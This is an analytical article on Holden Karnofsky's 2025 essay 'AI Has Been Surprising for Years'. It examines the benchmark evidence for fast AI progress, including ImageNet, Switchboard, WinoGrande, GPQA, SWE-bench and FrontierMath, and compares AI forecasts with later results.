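# Holden Karnofsky's "AI Has Been Surprising for Years": the essay, its evidence and its reception

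## The essay and its argument

*AI Has Been Surprising for Years* is an essay on artificial intelligence and public policy by Holden Karnofsky. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, published it on January 6, 2025. Karnofsky argues that AI used to have limits anyone could point to but no longer has any stable enough to plan around, so governments have to reckon with dangers that nobody can observe yet. Most of the recent evidence concerns large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language, and which underlie products like ChatGPT.

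Karnofsky came to AI from philanthropy. He co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and then Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). According to the Carnegie Endowment's profile *Holden Karnofsky*, Open Philanthropy has been one of the largest philanthropic funders of AI risk reduction since 2015. He left on April 29, 2024 to become a visiting scholar at Carnegie. Open Philanthropy's announcement, *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (Berger, 2024), quoted his plans to work out which AI capabilities could raise the risk of a global catastrophe, how to spot them early, and what protections they would call for.

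Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, reported in February 2025 that Karnofsky had joined the AI company Anthropic in January, the same month the essay was published. A company spokesperson confirmed the hire. The report doesn't give the day he started, so he may have joined just before or just after publication. He works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the risks of its own models.

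He also has money at stake. Two papers he wrote for Carnegie in December 2024, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* and *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, both end by disclosing that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her. The main text of the January essay does not repeat the disclosure. When he announced his Carnegie post in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), a reader guessed that he might be among the ten people with the most to lose from a pause in AI development. Karnofsky replied that the conflict of interest was significant and wasn't going away, but that he had publicly said the world would pause if it were up to him, and that his proposals would, if anything, lower the value of the shares. In July 2025 he said he was "not exactly a neutral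 party" about Anthropic in an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

The conflict of interest matters less for the essay's facts, which are mostly public test results, than for its choice of facts and its informal judgements. The message that "AI will soon do whatever an expert can do at a keyboard" is also welcome to investors in an AI company, whatever it implies for regulation.

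### Benchmarks, human baselines and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with each other and with people. For example, somebody could write 10,000 questions about railway timetables, fix the right answers, and score each AI system by the share it gets right. The human baseline is the score of a chosen group of people against which AI scores are compared. If twenty station clerks took the test and averaged 92 percent, that would be the baseline. The baseline depends on who is chosen. If passengers took the test instead, they might average 70 percent, and a system scoring 80 percent would be "above human level" instead of well below it.

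In the second year the best system scores 93 percent and beats the clerks. The fifth-best scores 75, so the test still separates good systems from weaker ones. Two years later the top five all score between 98.0 and 98.7 percent. The benchmark is now saturated, meaning the best systems score too high for it to be useful in distinguishing them.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn this into a number. They divide the gap between the best score (s₁) and the fifth-best (s₅) by the error to expect from a test with n questions:

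R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n ]

Akhtar and colleagues use √n instead of the textbook n, so that a few very large tests don't dominate the comparison. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which runs from 0 to 1. For the timetable test, R is about 3.6 in the second year and the index is practically zero. Two years later R is about 0.4 and the index is 0.86, which falls in the band they label high. When the top systems score close together but far below the maximum, they call it stagnation instead, because a new kind of system may still pull ahead. By their measure, nearly half of 60 language benchmarks show saturation.

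Akhtar and colleagues leave human baselines out of this definition because they are often missing or inconsistently measured, and because a test can still rank AI systems after the best of them has outperformed people. Karnofsky mostly tracks a different event, when AI reaches the human baseline. The two often happen close together, but a claim about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

### From easy tasks to unseen risks

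Karnofsky starts from the linguist Steven Pinker's 1994 remark about AI research that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard." Until about a decade before the essay, it was easy to name things that almost everybody does without effort but machines did badly. Karnofsky's examples are recognising the object in a photograph, transcribing speech, and working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Pinker's examples also included lifting a pencil and walking across a room. Karnofsky does not follow those up, which limits the scope of his conclusion.

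According to Karnofsky's table, AI passed human performance on tests of the three skills between 2015 and 2022. He adds, as an informal judgement, that none of the three is a major challenge any more, and he invites readers to test this by uploading a picture or talking to a chatbot.

After that, the tests got harder and AI matched humans on them sooner. Older benchmarks compared specialised programs with ordinary people, while the prominent newer ones compare general-purpose systems with experts. AI matched humans on the photograph test five years after its launch, and Time magazine describes gaps measured in years as typical of that period. Karnofsky points to a chart from Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, that shows AI reaching human level faster and faster on newer benchmarks. The following edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), describes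 researchers turning to harder tests because the best systems had saturated several standard ones.

Karnofsky himself raises a good objection to this step. People who design benchmarks have reason to choose tests that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current systems, because results at either extreme are dull. Tests chosen this way will show big gains almost automatically. But designers presumably had the same incentive in 2010, and systems took longer to master their tests. The incentive therefore explains why systems master benchmarks, but it doesn't explain the recent increase in speed as well.

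Karnofsky then cites evidence from outside the tests, including a working paper's finding that Americans adopted generative AI faster than they had adopted the personal computer or the internet. He also cites business surveys, productivity studies of coders and consultants, and driverless taxis. Adoption is fairly weak evidence of ability, because people can use a chatbot on a phone they already own. The productivity studies are more direct evidence.

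Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whose criticism of one language benchmark Karnofsky cites, had already objected to similar claims from the AI Index. Her post *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* takes its title from the *Nature* headline it disputes. She argues that a system can beat people on a test named after an ability without beating them at the ability itself. The system may have seen the questions in training, or may rely on patterns from very similar ones. It may exploit an accidental cue, like the skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs. A high score also may not correlate with real-world performance the way it does for people.

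Mitchell's objection affects the two halves of Karnofsky's conclusion very differently. Karnofsky goes on to claim that nobody can now draw up a lasting list of what AI cannot do. That claim doesn't require AI to have mastered reading or vision in general. The evidence for a limit was that systems failed a test, and that evidence is gone once they pass it, even by a trick.

In the last step of the argument, Karnofsky infers that risks invisible today could matter soon. He lists automated cyberattacks, the spread of expertise in chemical and biological weapons, power imbalances from rapid changes in research capacity, and effects on jobs. This step requires more than the earlier ones because the abilities have to be real. In his December paper on tripwires, Karnofsky noted the gap between passing tests in a controlled setting and raising risks in the world. The essay offers less evidence that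 AI has closed this gap than that it has overcome its old limits.

### The central prediction

Karnofsky makes the prediction near the end, under the heading "If a Human Can Do It . . ." He writes that if we can define a task and a human, even an expert, can complete it digitally, "the odds are good that an AI may be able to do it too." The time frame he gives is "sometime in the coming years."

That sentence is heavily hedged. "The odds are good" gives no number, and "may be able to" adds a second hedge. "The coming years" could mean two years or fifteen. The sentence doesn't mention cost or reliability, so an expensive system that succeeds only now and then might count. It would be hard to say when, or by what result, the prediction had failed. Near the start of the essay, Karnofsky puts the same thought more boldly, writing that for almost anything a human can do, there is a real chance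 that an AI will be able to do it, "and soon." He should be held to the later version, which is narrower in scope and looser about time.

Karnofsky uses "digitally" to mean through interfaces that AI systems can use too, without a physical presence, a particular legal status "and so on." The tripwires paper has a fuller version, in which he pictures AI as a remote worker who can converse, write code, make plans and use the internet, but can't do jobs that depend on physical presence or relationships. For instance, he considers AI that finds flaws in software but leaves out AI as an in-person spy. On this reading, the prediction covers a very large share of expert work, including drafting a contract and reading a scan, but not signing a contract as a legal party or setting a bone.

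### What Karnofsky concedes

Karnofsky's essay itself includes some of the strongest reasons for caution. The human baseline for the photograph test came from two people, and the researchers gave no detailed criteria for choosing them. The pictures were well lit with an obvious subject, so matching humans on them is little evidence of how well AI sees in poor light. Of the twenty-one benchmarks in the AI Index he used, AI was at or near human level on eight and well behind on three, and the other ten had no human baseline.

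Karnofsky also lists failures that no competent person would show, which he calls "idiosyncratic weaknesses." Language models make things up. A model could name Tom Cruise's mother and then fail to say who her son was. Models did worse on mathematics problems when somebody changed the numbers or added a clause, and they miscounted the letter R in "strawberry." These failures support his view that AI's limits are hard to map, since no one would have guessed them from human experience. But they also mean that success on one task is a poor guide to success on similar tasks, which makes it harder to infer dangerous abilities from test scores.

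On policy, Karnofsky refers readers to earlier pieces on if-then commitments (promises to take set precautions if an AI system is found to have a specified dangerous capability) and on developing safety practices by releasing them early and revising them. He offers no policy programme in the essay and leaves open whether such ideas will work.

### Fast is not the same as surprising

Most of the evidence in "AI Has Been Surprising for Years" is about how fast AI has progressed, but whether that progress is surprising depends on what people expected beforehand. If AI outperformed the clerks on the timetable test fourteen months after the test's release, that would be fast. But if forecasters had expected it to take twelve months, it would also be slightly later than predicted.

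The two claims also need different evidence. Showing fast progress requires scores and dates. Showing that forecasts failed requires predictions written down in advance, with thresholds clear enough to check, and it requires the successful predictions as well as the failures. The need to include successes is easy to miss because a professor who loses a bet against AI within months usually makes a better story than a sceptic who stays right for six years.

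By that standard, Karnofsky offers a lot of evidence on speed but rather little on surprise. He writes early on that AI reached parity on many recent benchmarks "much faster than expected," without saying whose expectations he means. He discusses formal forecasts in only one passage, about a contest on competition mathematics in which AI beat even the most aggressive predictions. He also cites some benchmark authors who thought AI would take longer to master their tests, and two public challenges, from an entrepreneur and an economics professor, that AI met soon afterwards. These expectations were wrong, but Karnofsky picked this handful of cases to illustrate his point, and only the contest involved a group of forecasters registering predictions that others could score.

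The difference affects what policymakers should do. They can work to a schedule if progress is fast but forecastable, and the danger is that legislation takes longer than the schedule allows. If progress defies forecasts, they need precautions that don't depend on a date. Karnofsky favors the second conclusion, describing a landscape of potential risks that is "dynamic and unpredictable." This is in some tension with his central prediction, which is itself a forecast. He could answer that forecasters tend to expect too little too late, so a vague prediction of "sooner than you think" is safer than a precise one. That would be a good answer if the bias is real, but it depends on the record of past forecasts, the part of the case for which he gives the least evidence.

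## The tests that AI systems came to pass, 2010 to 2026

Karnofsky's argument that AI has progressed quickly relies mainly on a handful of tests. Most of his numbers match the original papers, but a few of his dates don't, and his speech recognition result covers only the easier half of the test he names.

### Photographs and phone calls

In the ImageNet challenge, launched in 2010, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per picture and was marked correct if any of them matched the picture's label. The 2010 winner still got 28.2 percent of the pictures wrong, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014).

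Both human figures come from the same paper. One annotator practised on 500 pictures, labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1 percent wrong. This one person's score is the "human level" on ImageNet. The other annotator practised on 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0 percent wrong, and about half of those errors happened because they hadn't noticed that the right category was on the list. More than a third of the first annotator's mistakes were mix-ups between similar kinds of thing, mostly animals. The pictures include over 120 breeds of dog, so a good score depends partly on telling breeds apart.

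In February 2015, He, Zhang and colleagues reported an error rate of 4.94 percent in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), the first result below 5.1 percent. That lead means very little, because a score based on 1,500 pictures has a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way. But the winning system later that year reached 3.57 percent, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which is a clear lead, so the date of 2015 holds. The organisers retired the classification contest after the 2017 winner reached 2.25 percent. He, Zhang and colleagues warned that their result didn't show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.

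The labels were also worse than the organisers thought. Russakovsky and colleagues had found about 5 wrong labels in their 1,500 pictures. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the validation set, a separate part of the dataset, and judged about 12 percent of the original labels incorrect. A third of the pictures showed objects from more than one category. A program trained on a million pictures can pick up the labellers' habits, including the bad ones, but a person with 500 practice pictures mostly can't. When Volkov and colleagues scored systems against the new labels, conventionally trained image classifiers gained at most 1.2 percent, while general-purpose models gained 5 to 6 percent. This is roughly the pattern to expect if the classifiers had partly learned to predict the original labels instead of the objects pictured.

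For speech, Karnofsky uses a set of recorded American phone calls from 2000. The error rate is the number of words that a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. Error rates on this kind of speech fell from 43 percent in 1995 to 15.2 percent in 2004, according to *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015), and then stayed about there for years. *Deep Speech* (2014) lists 16.1 percent for what is probably the 2011 system he has in mind. So his figure of "over 15 percent" is right, and it comes from the end of this plateau.

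In October 2016, Microsoft announced that its system had matched people at transcribing conversational speech. To measure human accuracy, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, had added the test recordings without comment to a commercial transcription firm's weekly work. The transcribers had an error rate of 5.9 percent, and Microsoft's system had 5.8. To check the human figure, IBM's Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, had transcribers play each recording several times. The best transcriber's error rate was 5.1 percent after a colleague's corrections. IBM's own system had 5.5 percent, so no system had yet reached human level by this stricter standard. That August, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition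 System*, reported 5.1 percent. Because the human error rate depends on how much effort the transcribers make, "2016–2017" is a fairer date for human parity than either year alone.

The missing half of the 2000 test set, CallHome, is harder. It has calls between friends and relatives, while the Switchboard half has calls between strangers on an assigned topic. On CallHome, IBM's best transcriber had an error rate of 6.8 percent, and IBM's system had a rate of 10.3 percent. Saon and colleagues called parity there "a distant dream". They also pointed out that the systems had been trained on recordings of 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers.

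On the Switchboard half, at least, the machines' lead has since become clear. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, corrected mistakes in the reference transcripts and loosened the scoring rules. The best research system then scored 2.3 percent, against 4.3 and 4.8 percent for the two most accurate human transcription services. (The system did have the advantage of receiving the calls already cut into short pieces.)

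### The trophy and the suitcase

A Winograd schema tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed a collection of these schemas as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation.

A Winograd schema is a sentence with two nouns and a pronoun, in which changing a word changes which noun the pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" is the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small," "it" is the suitcase. Both versions have to sound natural, and neither may contain a giveaway. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of schemas that fail. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" fails because pills can't be pregnant. A sentence in which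 a racecar passes a school bus because "it was going so fast" fails because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

The test then uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random. A program that always chooses the first noun will give the same answer to both versions, so on average it gets half the questions right. A program has to use the changed word to do better.

Good schemas are hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the early ones, managed about three an hour, and the standard set has only 273 sentences. That shortage affected the 2016 contest. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that six programs entered and none got past the first round. That round used 60 pronoun problems taken from existing texts, without the paired sentences, so the contest never reached the schemas proper. Sources differ on the best score, but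 both reported figures can fairly be called near chance. Kocijan and colleagues give 58 percent, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 21* gives 48 percent for the winners and 45 percent for random guessing.

The Winograd Schema Challenge prize required 90 percent correct answers. In *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016), 21 people gave the intended answer 91 percent of the time, which supports Karnofsky's remark that the threshold was about human level. But the organisers then kept the items that people agreed on most reliably, so people would presumably have done better on the contest itself.

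Three years later the problem was mostly solved. In May 2019 a system by Kocijan and others scored 72.5 percent on the 273 sentences, and in November one by Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues scored 90.1 percent. In *WINOGRANDE* (2020), Sakaguchi and colleagues doubted that such scores reflected common sense. For a new test, also called WinoGrande, they paid crowd workers to write about 44,000 sentences, in pairs, and used a simple program to find and discard those with statistical clues to the answer.

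People scored 94 percent on the WinoGrande test. Karnofsky says the best AI methods scored 59 to 74 percent when it came out, but notes by tkukurin (2021), in *Back to Square One*, give a range of 59.4 to 79.1 percent, "15-35%" below people. Only the second range fits that gap, so his 74 is probably a slip for 79. His table says AI passed people in 2022 because he cites a model from that year, with some tuning for the test, that scored 96.1 percent. He also cites GPT-4, a general-purpose model, which scored 87.5 percent in 2023 with almost no tuning. That was still below the human score, and his argument is about general-purpose models.

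### What Mitchell's criticism leaves standing

Melanie Mitchell had criticized WinoGrande before either of those scores was reported. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (2021), she wrote that the quality of the crowd workers' sentences was uneven and that the filter was too crude to catch every shortcut a large model might find. The filter also judged sentences individually, so it sometimes removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other.

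Mitchell illustrates a shortcut with a sentence about a sports car that passed a mail truck because "it was going faster." A model that links sports cars with "fast" and mail trucks with "slow" can identify what "it" refers to, both here and in the version with "slower," without understanding either sentence. Losing the paired versions matters for a different reason, which is that a program that gives the same answer to both scores 50 percent if each counts separately, but zero if it has to get both right. Mitchell cites a follow-up study that scored models in this stricter way and found them much less accurate than people.

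Others have found similar problems. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's creators, call many WinoGrande items flawed. They also report that simple word associations solve 37 of the challenge's original 273 sentences. In *WinoWhat* (2025), Gevers, De Marez and colleagues reworded every item in one part of WinoGrande, and the models they tested did worse on the new wording.

So the scores are poor evidence that AI has common sense, and the people who invented the test agree. They think the challenge has "largely been overcome" but the problem of commonsense reasoning hasn't. Karnofsky's argument, though, only requires that pronoun problems no longer be an example of what AI can't do. To use them as an example again, a critic would need pronoun problems that people find easy and current systems reliably fail, not just evidence that the old ones were badly written.

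### From language exercises to PhD questions

GLUE, a set of language tasks with a combined score, went unbeaten for even less time. Karnofsky's sentence reads as though GLUE came out in 2019, but it came out in 2018, the year Kocijan and colleagues give in their timeline. One of its tasks was made from Winograd schemas, and in 2018 the best systems did no better on it than a program that always gives the most common answer. By June 2019 a system had scored 89 percent on it. SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, came out in 2019, and systems passed its human baseline in January 2021, so "two years" is about right.

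GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65 percent. Skilled people from outside the field got 34 percent, despite having web access and spending more than half an hour on each question. Random guessing would have got 25 percent.

Karnofsky writes that an AI scored 59.5 percent on GPQA four months after the test was published, and that OpenAI's o1 beat the experts less than three months after that. The first interval is about right, since GPQA came out in November 2023 and Anthropic released the model in question, Claude 3 Opus, in March 2024. The second is wrong, because OpenAI first released a version of o1 in September 2024, six months after Claude 3 Opus. AI systems therefore took about ten months to beat the experts, not the less than seven that Karnofsky's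 intervals imply.

The 59.5 percent score also makes Claude 3 Opus look somewhat better than it was, because the model answered each question 32 times and submitted the most common answer. With one attempt, it scored about 50 percent. Both scores are for a selected subset of the questions, while the experts' 65 percent is for a larger set. The o1 result allows a more direct comparison because OpenAI recruited its own experts to answer the same subset. They scored about 70 percent, and o1 scored in the high 70s.

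### The tests Karnofsky called unfinished

SWE-bench gives an AI system the code of a real software project and a description of a bug or missing feature, then tests the system's changes. Its 2,294 problems come from GitHub, where programmers share code. When Karnofsky wrote, the best score had risen from under 5 percent to 22 percent in about a year. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had screened for quality, the best systems solved just over half.

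By November 2025 the best score on the Verified subset was about 81 percent. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the subset, stopped reporting results on it. OpenAI had reviewed a batch of problems that its models often failed and found that more than half had faulty tests, which could reject working code. It also found signs that models had seen the published solutions in training. Nobody knows the net effect of the faulty tests, which lower scores, and the leaked solutions, which raise them, so it is hard to say how much of the rise from just over half to 81 percent is real improvement, especially the last few points.

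FrontierMath is a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Karnofsky says the best score rose from 2 percent to around 25. The 25 percent was OpenAI's own figure for its o3 model, which it had announced in December 2024 but not yet released. OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many people, including some of the mathematicians who wrote problems, learned this only around the time of the o3 announcement. Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, and Epoch AI withheld some problems as a check.

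When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10 percent. The lower score doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have given its version more computing time, and the set of problems had changed. But policymakers reading the essay in January 2025 would have assumed that an outsider had checked the 25 percent figure, and none had. In Epoch AI's own tests, a model first reached about 25 percent in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. The essay was therefore about eight months early, which is an embarrassing error about what AI could do at the time but makes little difference to the trend.

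Newer models have overcome some of the small failures on his list more fully than others. Models miscounted the R's in "strawberry" largely because they process text in chunks of several letters, not letter by letter. Models like o1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can spell the word out and count. Reversed questions, like the one about Tom Cruise's mother, are harder to fix, because a model that learns a fact in one direction doesn't automatically learn the reverse. A system with web search can look up the answer, but the underlying weakness remains. Both examples are also so famous that models' training data probably includes them, so a correct answer to either is now almost no evidence that a model has overcome the weakness.

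### Did the designers just pick passable tests?

Karnofsky himself raises the objection that designers choose tasks slightly beyond the systems of the day. WinoGrande fits it well, because the best methods already scored up to 79 percent at the start. Its filter even exaggerated the later gains. Removing the problems that one program can solve lowers the first scores, and the next program can regain some of that loss simply by being different. But the best programs were near chance on pronoun problems in 2016 and at 2 percent on FrontierMath in 2024, so neither test would have looked nearly passable at the time.

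A harder problem is that benchmarks tend to become famous when systems make progress on them, while tests without progress get little attention. Kocijan and colleagues mention a list of 157 benchmarks for common sense alone, and the essay discusses a couple of them. A proper check would take every benchmark published in some year, say 2019, and count how many still show a gap between people and machines. The saturation survey by Akhtar and colleagues comes closest, but it doesn't compare machines with people.

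| Test | Launched | Human baseline | AI reached it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 2000 | Professional transcribers | 2016–2017 | About 17 years |
| ImageNet | 2010 | One practised annotator | 2015 | 5 years |
| WinoGrande | 2019 | Ordinary readers | 2022 | 3 years |
| SuperGLUE | 2019 | Ordinary readers | 2021 | Under 2 years |
| GPQA | 2023 | PhD-level experts | 2024 | 10 months |

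The apparent dramatic acceleration in the last column depends heavily on when each test was published. GPQA appeared when language models could already answer a fair number of such questions. If it had appeared in 2010, the table would list 14 years for it.

Karnofsky's better reply is that the tasks have changed. The older tests measured skills that nearly everyone has, such as recognising objects and following speech, though the people who set the human scores had some practice or training. Newer ones like GPQA require expert knowledge. If designers pick tasks just beyond what machines can manage, as the objection holds, their choices show where that boundary was at the time. In about a dozen years it moved from naming the animal in a photograph to graduate-level chemistry.

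Pinker's old remark poses a problem for this reply. If the hard problems are easy for machines, a chemistry exam might always have been easier than working out what a pronoun refers to, at least for a program trained on the textbooks. Moving from everyday tasks to expert ones then wouldn't necessarily mean moving to harder ones. But the order of events supports Karnofsky. AI systems didn't skip the four-year-old's tasks on the way to the chemist's, at least among tasks that can be done on a screen. They were scoring 90 percent on the pronoun questions four years before GPQA was written.

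## Forecasts and bets compared with results, 2021 to 2026

Karnofsky's best evidence that AI progress exceeded expectations comes from one forecasting contest. Since his essay came out, many more AI forecasts have reached their deadlines. Most were also too low, but some were about right and a few were much too high.

### Steinhardt's contest

MATH is a set of problems from math competitions for strong high-school students, and none of the problems are multiple choice. In 2021 the best model solved 6.9 percent of them. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper noted in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that computer science students who tried the problems scored between 40 and 90 percent.

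In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor whose group had created the MATH benchmark, launched a contest to predict the best scores on it and three other benchmarks. The 60 to 70 participants used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. They had to predict the scores for June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025.

The forecasters gave a probability distribution over all the possible scores, not just a single number. The median is the score that the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to fall above or below. The 90% credible interval is the range that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the result. A result far from the median isn't necessarily a bad miss, because the forecaster may have given a very wide interval. A result outside the interval is stronger evidence of a bad forecast, though even a perfectly calibrated forecaster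 should expect that one time in ten.

| Benchmark | Skill | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Recognising pictures despite deliberate tampering | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

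Of the four results, Karnofsky describes only the one for MATH. He leaves out the picture test, the only one that measured robustness, where progress was slower than forecast. If the four results were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would miss two or more of them about 5 percent of the time. They weren't independent, because scores on MATH and MMLU both rose as language models improved, so those two misses partly reflect the same surprise.

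Karnofsky writes that the MATH result was "wildly outside" the most aggressive predictions. "Wildly" is fair, because AI did in ten months roughly what the forecasters had expected to take almost four years. They had predicted 21 percent in 2023, 31 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. "Most aggressive" is harder to verify, because the published forecasts combine the group's predictions and some members may have gone higher. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, a participant, thought wider limits might have prevented the miss on MMLU but very probably not the one on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a separate team with a strong record, to predict the MATH score for 2026, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast.

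The 2022 miss was partly luck. Google published the 50.3 percent result on June 30, the day the forecasts came due. If it had published a day later, the best score available at the deadline would have been about 7 percent. The forecasters would have looked too optimistic in 2022 and missed badly in 2023 instead.

### What Minerva did differently

Google's Minerva, the model that scored 50.3 percent, started as PaLM, a general-purpose language model about three times the size of the largest that MATH's creators had tested. Google trained it further on 26 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of mathematical writing. Minerva wrote out its working, attempted each problem many times and submitted its most common answer. With one attempt per problem it scored 33.6 percent, and PaLM without the extra training scored 8.8 percent.

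Karnofsky's "minor adjustments" is a reasonable description of the method, since none of these steps needed a new kind of AI. But he is a little unfair to the benchmark's creators when he says they predicted that AI would need new types of breakthroughs. They wrote that if trends continued, substantial progress would take algorithmic improvements "rather than just scale". PaLM's 8.8 percent suggests they were right about scale. But like nearly everyone, they did not foresee how easy the improvements would be.

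Forecasters did better the next year. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 on MMLU. Steinhardt had registered his own predictions in July 2022. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, so he slightly overestimated progress on MATH and slightly underestimated it on MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. The Hypermind group got MATH within its range but missed MMLU badly again. Karnofsky's essay, written a year and a half after these results, doesn't mention them.

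### The $10,000 puzzle and the economics exam

In April 2024 Victor Taelin, a tech entrepreneur, offered $10,000 to anyone who could get a general-purpose language model to solve a puzzle he had designed, which involved rewriting a row of symbols according to a few fixed rules. He meant it as a test of "long-term reasoning" and of whether models could truly learn new problems. Someone claimed the money two days later. Entrants won by finding a prompt that made a model succeed, so the result did not show that a model would have solved the puzzle without that help.

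Bryan Caplan, an economics professor, bet in early 2023 that no AI would reliably score an A on his exams before 2029. Three months later GPT-4 got 73 out of 100, an A, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Karnofsky describes this as a concession. One A doesn't establish that a system gets them reliably, but the bet still had almost six years to run.

One counterexample refutes a claim that language models can never do something, but two chosen cases can't show that such claims usually fail. If fifty sceptics each name a task and AI does two of them within months, those two will get the press coverage. People who issue public challenges also tend to hold strong views, so their surprise is weak evidence of what a typical expert expected. Still, Taelin and Caplan stated their terms in advance, which most commentators on AI don't do.

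### Olympiad gold at 2.3 percent

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is a better test, because its organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. Its 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on world events. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school pupils. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6 percent. Across the olympiad and three benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, superforecasters had given the outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. This is a poor record, especially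 for the superforecasters, even allowing for the fact that unlikely events sometimes happen and that the four results share a cause.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not too cautious about new technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, but machines removed only 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

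### The forecasters who expected fast progress

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people on what would happen by the end of 2025. They were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI published the results, with the share of respondents' 80% credible intervals that contained the right answer:

| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that held the result |
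|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3's score of about 25 percent while the survey was open, so later respondents could base their forecasts on it. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that the score was already higher than the median forecast from people who had answered before the announcement.

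On the whole, people who expected fast progress predicted the benchmarks quite well. They did worse on events outside the tests. Revenue was almost double their median forecast, and they gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. That last miss matters more for Karnofsky's argument than any benchmark score because it concerns one of the dangers he lists.

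### A famous problem, 28 years early

The largest error on record is in a forecast about mathematics. In December 2024, a month before the essay, AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. It was the fourth survey in a series that began in 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054.

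In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, to regularly collect predictions from experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous math problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gives a 60 percent chance that AI will solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040, and a 10 percent chance by 2027. The experts disagreed a lot, and a quarter gave at least a 50 percent chance by 2030.

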